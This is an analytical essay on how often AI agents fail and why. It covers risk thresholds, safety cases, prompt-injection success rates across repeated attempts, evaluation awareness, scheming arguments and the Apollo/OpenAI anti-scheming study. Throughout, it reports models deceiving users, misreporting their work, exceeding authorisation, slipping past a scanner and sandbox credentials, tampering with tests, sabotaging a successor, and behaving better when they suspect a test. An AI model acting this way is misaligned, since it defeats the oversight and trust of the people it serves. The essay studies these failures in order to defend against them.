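Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers adopt risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be. For example, they wrote, an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. Developers were instead using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. The researchers observed that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was.

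A company that sets a risk threshold before testing a model will find it harder to decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable all along. Measuring harm in a common unit also helps it divide its safety spending sensibly between, say, cyberattacks and biological weapons. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a strict limit gives a company a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also argued that regulators had the most legitimate claim to set risk thresholds. They offered a framework for choosing the level but left the specific values to others.

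The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of the most advanced models. They must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and may also consider how it tends to behave and how likely harm is. When they compare a model with these tiers, they must include a safety margin in case their tests missed something, the model improves later or someone gets around its safeguards. They may release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and they must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification.

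The code's rules on accepting risk do not set a numerical limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance and cannot adjust the level just before a release. The AI Act does contain one precise figure. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That figure measures the size of the training run, not how often the model fails. The code's duties also fall on model providers, so the code does not set a tolerable failure rate for the agent of a shop that uses someone else's model to answer customers.

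Developers' policies also leave much to judgement. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three developers had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards proved insufficient. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a developer's commitment to explain how it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to "acceptable levels", a phrase with no number attached. Koessler and colleagues noted that OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework used the term "risk thresholds" for limits it defined by capability rather than risk.

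In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices fit the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. It covers catastrophic and systemic risks, so it leaves out most of the failures a business using an agent will encounter. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the call for safety cases

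On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

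Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. A single failure rate is therefore hard to interpret, because a developer might reduce unauthorised actions by making the agent give up more often.

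The press accounts give neither the model's failure rates nor the level OpenAI required, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model exceeded its authority in one run out of 100 or one in 10,000, or how much better its predecessor was. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of how the model behaved towards its users. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the decision, while noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described it as part of the normal course of business.

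The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI wants this documentation eventually to become a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

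A safety case for the deployment agent might claim that the agent will cause an irreversible loss less than once in 100 years. To support this, the company could show how often the agent issues destructive commands in tests, that its account has no permission to delete backups, and that engineers have restored the database from those backups. A critic could challenge each step, perhaps by finding a second account that the agent can use. A safety case can support a target failure rate too low to test directly, but only if the reviewers are competent and free to reject the case.

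OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's first guidelines, under which developers should penalise models that exploit their tests, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor training with a system that can pause a run automatically. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking a run, but the article gives no values for these thresholds. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment.

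OpenAI has since gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and the access it has. This is still a judgement rather than a published failure rate. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which may eventually set common limits. For now, companies that deploy agents have to set their own tolerable rate for each class of harm.

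## When attackers or the model influence which runs fail

An agent's failures may not occur at random, which a company has to consider even after it has set a tolerable failure rate. A worn valve is no more likely to stick when that would do the most damage, but an attacker can search for inputs that make an agent fail and use them repeatedly. A model that recognised high-stakes situations could also misbehave only in those. In either case, the failure rate over ordinary runs can be far lower than the rate that determines the company's losses.

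### Repeated attempts

An attacker has a reason to keep sending a request that only rarely makes an agent fail, unlike a customer whose unusual request happens to confuse it. Suppose someone emails hostile instructions to an agent, and each email has an independent 1% chance of making the agent hand over another customer's data. The attacker then has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

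Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because attackers can learn from failures. If an attacker learned enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, 30 attempts would have a 53% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% without learning. Software can learn this way too. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find such attacks. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

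An attacker can also practise on a different model, where the target company sees none of the failures, and then send the target only the most promising attack. Andy Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks in public contests run by the security company Gray Swan also worked on other models.

### Published success rates for prompt injection

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The support ticket in the earlier example is one case. In direct prompt injection, a user tries to override a company's instructions to its agent. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents because the attacker needs no account with the company and the user may never see the hostile text.

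Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the tests the company ran before releasing the model in July, shows how the success rate rises with repeated attempts. One test used 1,130 attacks from a contest in which people tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. The organisers chose attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while other developers' models may have had some. The last column of this table shows what 15 independent attempts would have achieved:

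| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The rates rose more slowly than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern in an earlier Gray Swan test, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in 100 would have succeeded 99% of the time. The rates were probably lower because successful attacks cluster in the easier scenarios, just as agents' other failures cluster by task.

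A low average failure rate offers little protection if the attacker can choose the scenario. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Overall, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, but all the successes came in one task, so its success rate was about 7.5%. An attacker who knew which task was weak would need about nine attempts for an even chance of success.

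In a similar test with 40 coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the tasks. When Anthropic turned on probes, which inspect what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it, the success rate fell to 0.18% and four tasks remained vulnerable. The attacker had trained against earlier models, so one that trained against Opus 5 might have done better. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know their target's details and risk detection each time they try.

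The best results came from agents that use a web browser. Professional testers made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and 3.7% of the attempts succeeded against Opus 5 on its own. None succeeded when Anthropic added both the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented the result optimistically but also cited OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. The safeguards explain much of the result, since 29.7% of the attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 on its own and none did with the safeguards on. A company that runs the same model in its own software without those safeguards should not expect every attempt to fail.

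Attackers' success rates also vary with the agent's environment. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

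Other developers have published less about repeated attempts. When VentureBeat compared four developers in mid-2026, OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection and Google gave none. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, compared with about 0.05% for direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a success rate of 2.87% against the later GPT-6 Sol. A single score doesn't determine how often repeated attempts would succeed. If one attempt succeeds 3% of the time, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds could be anywhere from 3%, if the attack always works in the same few scenarios and never in the rest, to 37%, if the attempts are independent. It could be higher still if attackers learn from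 earlier attempts.

Gray Swan began publishing independent figures in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate of any model. The highest was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that companies can run on their own machines.

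### The argument that 99% is a failing grade

In *100 percent*, Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, argues against accepting a defence that stops 99% of attacks. He compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form to try to make the website run them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command. Applied correctly, the technique works every time, and if programmers make a mistake they can fix it. Willison argues that if it worked only 99% of the time, no online activity that relies on such databases would be safe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he is equally suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

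Nobody has found an equivalent of parameterised queries that works inside a language model. The model receives its instructions and data as one stretch of text, and only learned tendencies determine which parts it obeys.

A company can limit an attacker's attempts, detect them and make them costly. In one public challenge, people sent about 6,000 emails to an AI assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to extract its secrets. Willison reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that every attempt failed and that Google suspended the assistant's account because of the volume of email. The suspension would have cut off a real attacker too, but also the assistant's owner.

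We can estimate how much detection helps. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the company identifies and blocks the attacker with probability d. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, then:

chance that the attacker succeeds = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of detection, and detection stops the attacker, they succeed only about 5% of the time, however many attempts they plan. But an attacker who can start again under a new identity gets another 5% chance each time, and 20 identities bring the total back to 63%. Raising the cost of attempts also has limits. If a successful attack is worth $10,000 and one attempt in 100 works, attacking remains profitable until each attempt costs more than $100. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so most of that cost would have to come from lost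 accounts and the risk of prosecution.

These defences also rely on one attacker making many attempts against one company. Anthropic notes that a single piece of text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 50,000 agents belonging to different companies each read the page once, and the attack works 1% of the time, it will compromise about 500 of them, and no company will have seen more than one attempt.

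Whether 99% is good enough therefore depends on what a successful attack can do. It may be enough for an agent that can only issue $20 refunds, if the company notices a sudden rise in refunds and can stop them. For an agent that can release customer records, which nobody can take back, Willison's standard is the right one. Developers' progress doesn't change this much. Anthropic added safeguards that cut the success rate of attacks on its Opus 4.5 browser agent from 8% to 1.4%, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk. The article also mentions FIDES, which Microsoft designed to rule out indirect injections altogether by restricting how untrusted information can flow through an agent. That is closer to Willison's standard.

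### A model that selects its moments

Suppose that nobody attacks the agent, that it misbehaves in one run in 1,000, and that the stakes are high in 1% of its runs, perhaps because it can reach the payroll or the backups. Over 100,000 runs, it will misbehave about 100 times. If those failures are random, about one of them will fall among the 1,000 high-stakes runs. But if the model misbehaves only when the stakes are high, all of them will, and it will fail in about 10% of those runs.

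The overall rate does put a ceiling on the rate in high-stakes runs:

highest possible rate in high-stakes runs = overall failure rate / share of runs with high stakes

If only one run in 1,000 has high stakes, an agent that fails in one run in 1,000 overall could fail in every high-stakes run. If 1% of runs have high stakes and a company wants at most one in 1,000 of those to fail, it would need an overall failure rate of at most one in 100,000 if that rate were its only evidence.

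Testing high-stakes tasks separately can address this, but only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. A model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change its behaviour. Even without any scheming, it may take more care when it suspects a test, as staff do during an inspection, or less care because it expects its actions to have no real consequences.

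Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest Fable and Mythos models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. The new model may be more restrained, but if suspecting a test makes a model more cautious, its greater suspicion would also lower this rate.

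A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than its predecessors did, but when Anthropic's researchers examined its internal activity, they found cases in which it took account of a grader without mentioning one.

### Whether a model would wait

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the classic argument that good behaviour under test may prove little. Suppose an AI system has goals that its developers would reject, and is intelligent enough to understand its position. It would see that its developers would correct it or switch it off if it misbehaved early. So it would cooperate while it was weak and act on its own goals only when nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this switch a treacherous turn.

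Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examined how machine learning could produce a model that schemes, meaning that it performs well in training in order to gain power later. A model whose goal is to help can score just as well, so the scores do not reveal the motive. Carlsmith argued that a wide range of goals would give a model a reason to scheme, which makes training more likely to arrive at one of them. But he also argued that effort spent on scheming could make a model worse at its tasks, and that training might change the goals the model was trying to protect. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer once models were capable of scheming.

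Critics can object that current models lack stable long-term goals. Anthropic used automated tools to review about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training and found no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals. It also monitored its own staff's use of the model and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. These attempts were aimed at completing the user's task. In one case, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to guess the password, a risk that a model saving its misbehaviour for an important moment would be unlikely to take.

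Current models may also be too inconsistent to wait for a real opportunity to misbehave. Every copy would have to hold back in every tempting test, because one slip could expose the rest. A model that slipped about once in 14,000 tests would have only an even chance of getting through 10,000 without a slip. But agents' behavior varies from run to run, as Anthropic found when it reran its internal research model.

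The argument from inconsistency is weaker than it looks, because a model could wait without remembering earlier runs or following a long plan if it had a steady tendency to behave well whenever it seemed to be observed. Investigators could also mistake a slip for an ordinary error. The evidence about goals is limited too, because some of it comes from tests and monitoring that a strategic model would try to satisfy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

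On balance, strategic waiting is a poor explanation for most of the failures developers have reported so far. But one of the better reasons to think a model could not wait is that agents are inconsistent over long tasks. Developers are working hard to make them more consistent, and if they succeed, that reason will no longer apply.

### Separating random from selective failure

An experiment could vary the stakes while keeping the task the same. For example, testers could ask an agent to clear out a database table, telling it in some runs that the table is a spare copy and in others that it is the only record of customers' orders. If the agent's true failure rate in high-stakes runs were 10%, 50 such runs would include at least one failure 99.5% of the time. Both versions must require the same commands, because real high-stakes work is often harder, which would make honest mistakes more common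 in those runs too.

Testers could also vary the signs that a task is a test. A failure rate that rose as those signs disappeared would suggest that the model was choosing when to fail. Mythos 5 mostly kept misbehaving when Anthropic made the internet in its transcript look more real, which counts against the idea that it misbehaved only when it thought the harm was real.

An agent that makes honest mistakes should make them about as often whether or not it believes anyone is watching, and it has no reason to falsify its report afterwards. If failures are concentrated in runs where the agent believes logging is off, an honest mistake is a much less plausible explanation. Investigators would still need to check what the agent had read, since an attacker can also inject an instruction to hide what the agent has done.

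Examining a model's internal activity may help where its words do not. In one run, Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command its instructions prohibited and did not tell the user. Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into text. The output suggested that the model represented the action as deceptive and was considering how a grader would view it, although this was not a training exercise. Such translations are uncertain, but if this one is right, a model can conceal a violation out of a habit learned in training, without any long-term plan.

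A company can compare an agent's failure rate in tests with its failure rate on comparable real tasks. A higher rate on the real tasks would show that the tests were missing something. Similar rates would be evidence against selective failure, if the company detects most of the real failures. This comparison is hardest for the most dangerous tasks, because they are rare and no company wants to let an agent fail at them to collect data.

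## Why training leaves some failures behind

Developers can't remove every rare failure before release, so some remain that attackers, or a model choosing when to misbehave, could exploit. Training removes a large share of the misbehaviour developers look for. The rest remains because it never occurs during training, because graders don't penalise it, because it arises only in unfamiliar situations, or because training makes it less likely without making it impossible.

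### Failures that training never samples

In reinforcement learning, a model learns directly only from its own runs, which a grader scores. If each update uses a batch of 512 runs, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 40% chance of appearing in a given batch, and one that occurs once in 100,000 runs has a 0.5% chance. Over 2,000 batches, or about a million runs, the first failure will appear about 1,000 times, the second about ten times, and one that occurs once in ten million runs probably not at all.

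Many training methods run the model several times on each task and compare the scores. If every run in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model with 14 billion parameters to fix real software bugs. The model succeeded so rarely that nearly every group consisted entirely of failures, and after 146 updates it was no better at fixing bugs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which researchers set a reward for producing a particular quotation. The model never produced it during training, so it never earned the reward or learned the quotation.

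Both studies concern rare successes, but the same arithmetic applies to rare failures. If an agent almost always behaves well, the runs in nearly every group are equally good, so training has nothing to correct in those groups.

Progress also slows as a failure becomes rarer. Consider a model that chooses between a good action, which scores 1, and a failure, which scores 0. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the speed at which training lowers a small failure rate p is roughly proportional to p². One factor of p arises because the model has to fail before training can penalise the failure. The other arises because the same adjustment to the model's internal numbers changes a small probability by less than a large one. It follows that:

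1/p after training = 1/p before training + c × amount of training

Here c is a constant that depends on the size of each update. Lowering the failure rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 raises 1/p by 900, and lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises 1/p by 9,000. Each tenfold reduction therefore takes ten times as much training as the one before. Practical methods often rescale their updates, which can speed up these reductions, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also found that training gives rare outputs small and infrequent updates.

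Training can still reduce failures it never samples. A model that learns not to fake a test result may also stop faking sales figures. And when training makes common good answers more likely, it leaves less probability for everything else. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* describes rare correct answers losing probability this way, and rare failures could too.

Developers can also write tasks that make a rare failure common in training, but only if they know what triggers it. If an unusual date format makes an agent fail half the time, as in the earlier example, a few dozen tasks with that format would produce many failures for training to correct.

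### Graders that miss or reward failures

Even if a failure appears in training, it has to cost the model marks. Suppose an agent must make a program pass a set of tests, and can either solve the problem honestly or tamper with the tests. An honest attempt succeeds with probability s. The grader catches tampering with probability c and gives it no marks, but otherwise gives it full marks. Tampering then has the higher expected score whenever:

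1 − c > s

If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 20% of tampering for honesty to earn more reward on average. That threshold rises to 95% if honest attempts succeed 5% of the time. On an impossible task, tampering earns more than honesty unless the grader catches all of it or rewards the agent for admitting that it cannot do the task.

If tampering is penalized, a grader can deter it while catching a smaller share of attempts, but the penalty discourages only the kinds of tampering that the grader can catch. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about Apollo Research's work with OpenAI, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn argued that this could produce a model that schemes. If cheating is still the best way to score well and the developer penalizes lying, a model under enough pressure will learn to cheat in ways the grader does not notice. Because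 models think about graders so often, he speculated that developers use many flawed tasks that reward cheating. GPT-5, for example, sometimes considered what a grader would want even in ordinary use.

In July 2026 Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning used for production models increases reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model might behave well where it expects a grader to notice misbehaviour and worse elsewhere. So a fall in visible misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems.

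### Longer runs and unfamiliar situations

Hobbhahn guessed that developers were training models mostly on tasks of one to three hours, and expected tasks lasting days or weeks to follow. An agent that trained on short tasks and then works for a week will spend most of that time in circumstances its training did not cover. It may rely on a summary of its earlier work that leaves out a restriction the user set on the first day. It will also meet more obstacles, such as the security scanner that an OpenAI agent evaded by splitting a token in two.

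Training on longer tasks would help with this but might create new problems. Hobbhahn pointed out that money, computing power, internet access and staying switched on are useful for many long tasks, so training on such tasks could teach a model to prefer them. He wanted researchers to test whether this already happens.

Short tasks can be unfamiliar too, because a model receives far more of them in use than before release. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in use would include about 100. Customers' use also exposes the model to software, policies and attacks that did not exist during training.

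### Low probabilities that never reach zero

A language model gives some probability to every possible next word. Training changes these probabilities but does not reduce any of them to zero. Software around the model can discard very unlikely words, but a harmful action often consists of ordinary ones. For example, a command that deletes a live database may differ from a harmless command only in the database's name.

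Developers also usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, so that it keeps its other abilities. A common method subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts. If an output is either good or a failure, and training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, then for any given prompt:

new odds of failure = old odds × e^(−Δ/λ)

Here Δ is the difference in score between a good output and a failure, and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model fails once in 100 attempts and Δ is 1. If λ is 0.1, the new failure rate is about one in 2.2 million. If λ is 0.2, it is about one in 15,000. Neither rate is zero. If the grader scores a failure as highly as a good output, Δ is zero and the failure rate does not change. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives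 the highest reward any method can achieve at a given distance from the starting model, but even that limit assumes an ideal grader.

A small remaining probability could matter a great deal if the right prompt can raise it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such prompts exist under certain assumptions. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved component, with weight 1 − α. They also assume that every sentence has a score for some behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The theorem requires three things:

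- The weight α is greater than zero, however small.
- The bad component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
- Each additional sentence written by the bad component is, on average, evidence that the text came from that component and not the good one. The strength of this evidence, measured as a natural logarithm, is always more than β.

For any small number ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most about this many sentences:

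(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

The proof treats each sentence of the prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text. Before any prompt, the odds that it is the bad component are α to 1 − α. Each prompt sentence typical of that component multiplies the odds by about e^β, so after enough such sentences the bad component dominates what the model writes next.

If α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, five sentences are enough. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one raises the limit by only about one sentence.

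Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a model that Meta had trained to be helpful and harmless. They could not extract a bad component from it, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the copy's sentences as prompts. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough, which was close to what they observed. β was about five times as high for this model as for a version without the safety training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger with the right text.

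The theorem is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that a prompt can trigger any behaviour the model has a finite probability of showing. It requires the bad component to stay bad whatever the prompt. A model that could recover after a few bad sentences might not contain such a component, and neither might an agent that occasionally misreads a table's name. The proof also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and an attacker would still have to find it and get it past any separate filter. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect attacks on models, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its agent will fail in ordinary work.

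### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether residual failures matter depends partly on whether developers can correct them as they appear. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much on their own. Only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions, or even one, can do unacceptable damage before anyone can retrain the model.

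Suppose the support agent from the earlier example starts mishandling a new kind of ticket, which makes up 50 of the 50,000 tickets it handles each day. Each mistake costs $20, so if the developer takes a week to notice the problem and retrain the model, the company loses $7,000. The deployment agent's first disaster costs $2 million, and retraining afterwards does not restore the data.

Christiano gives a mathematical version of the low-stakes goal. The total loss, compared with a model that always acts as intended, should grow no faster than:

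ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the delay before training can use new data, and T is the number of decisions. If the number of decisions quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. Mathematicians can prove limits like this for simple models. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, but nobody has proved it.

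In low-stakes settings, developers do not have to anticipate every unfamiliar situation, because they can keep training on whatever the agent encounters, but they still need a grader that recognises the failures. Christiano also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a catastrophe if people cannot understand what the AI is doing. For example, an agent that quietly falsified one figure a day could do great harm even if no one decision was disastrous.

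### The anti-scheming study

In the best-documented attempt to train out one kind of misbehaviour, published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to reduce covert actions in two of OpenAI's released models, o3 and o4-mini. Penalising deception might teach a model to hide it better, so they used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts.

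The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, whatever other instructions or pressures the model faces. If the model is unsure whether an action violates the principles, it must assume the action does. If it cannot complete a task without violating them, it must refuse and tell someone. It must also report any violations, share its reasoning and intentions with people, and apply the principles in unfamiliar situations without inventing excuses.

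The researchers first ran the models on training tasks with these principles in the prompt. They kept only the runs in which a model acted properly and cited the principles in its reasoning. They then trained the models to imitate those runs with the principles removed from the prompt, so that the models had to recall them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on similar tasks and scored only the actions. If they had also scored the reasoning, the models might have learned to write whatever reasoning the grader scored highly.

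Many of the training tasks were impossible to complete without secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to refuse and raise the problem. A model could have scored perfectly on these tasks by always refusing, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks that the model could complete honestly, and rewarded it for completing them.

The tests were deliberately different from the training tasks. Other researchers built them separately, using different methods. The 26 evaluations covered more than 180 environments and included sabotage, cheating on tasks and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. OpenAI also ran a separate test based on realistic conversations with ChatGPT, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. The table gives the main results:

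| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in OpenAI's chat test | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| Runs in which o3 mentioned being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Runs in which o4-mini mentioned being tested | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, even though the training had used only one narrow kind of covert action. But deception in the chat test fell by only about half. OpenAI cautioned that the two reductions are hard to compare because the chat test used a different method, and said it did not fully understand why the second was smaller. The smaller reduction is still a reason not to assume that a thirtyfold improvement in one set of tests will carry over to ordinary use.

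The covert actions that remained included serious misbehaviour. Sometimes a model reasoned as if it had never learned the principles, or cited the principle against deception and then deceived someone anyway. Very rarely, it misrepresented the principles, for instance by claiming that they required it to lie.

### How much evaluation awareness explains

The models might have learned to recognise tests of honesty instead of learning to be honest. Researchers checked whether recognising a test changed o3's behaviour by editing its reasoning and letting it continue from there. When they removed passages about being tested, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such passages into other runs, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Recognising a test therefore caused some of the good behaviour, but many runs were still covert after the passages were inserted.

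Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of runs. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those runs, that would account for only about a third of the fall in covert behavior from 13% to 0.4%. But the count included only clear statements, and the models may often have suspected a test without mentioning it. The researchers also found that ordinary training can increase awareness more than anti-scheming training does. In a separate OpenAI run meant only to improve a model's abilities, explicit mentions of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%.

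### Hidden goals and later training

The researchers also tested whether anti-scheming training would work on a model that already had a bad goal. They first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, GPT-5, though it never had access to the real GPT-5. The model then became more likely to take other kinds of covert action. Anti-scheming training made it much less likely to attempt the sabotage or hide it. Afterwards, it sometimes announced that it would sabotage GPT-5, did so, and emailed people to tell them.

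Open sabotage is easier to stop than secret sabotage, but the researchers could still find situations in which the model secretly acted on its hidden goal. They also did not train the model to resist the anti-scheming training, so a model that deliberately protected its goals might be harder to correct. In October 2026 Apollo reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour.

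Later training can also undo some of the improvement. The researchers trained the anti-scheming version of o4-mini further in coding, using more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The share of runs in which the model cited the principles fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and it treated them a little more like suggestions. A developer that adds new skills to a model after safety training should therefore repeat the safety tests.

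### Why 0.4% is not a production rate

Like o3's original 13%, the 0.4% applies only to situations that made covert action useful. If one run in 1,000 of a company's ordinary work presents such a situation, and the agent acts covertly in 0.4% of those runs and never in the rest, its overall rate will be one in 250,000. If one run in five presents such a situation, perhaps because the company often assigns tasks the agent cannot finish, the overall rate will be one in 1,250.

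The rate within tempting situations could also be higher in real use, because the agent would have less reason to suspect a test. About six people spent several days reading the models' reasoning, and they counted a covert action only if the reasoning showed an unmistakable intention to deceive. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser standard might have doubled every rate. The rates are averages over a mix of tests that the researchers chose, and no company's workload is likely to match that mix.

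### What newer models show

Developers have since reported that models misbehave less but show more awareness of being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that, averaged across 24 environments, GPT-5 acted deceptively about half as often as a comparison model. In 14% of runs, GPT-5 showed awareness that its alignment was being tested. These runs were less deceptive overall, but Apollo found no consistent relationship within individual environments, so it stopped treating the overall pattern as clear evidence that awareness made GPT-5 behave better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested far more often than GPT-5, in 54% of runs on Apollo's strictest measure.

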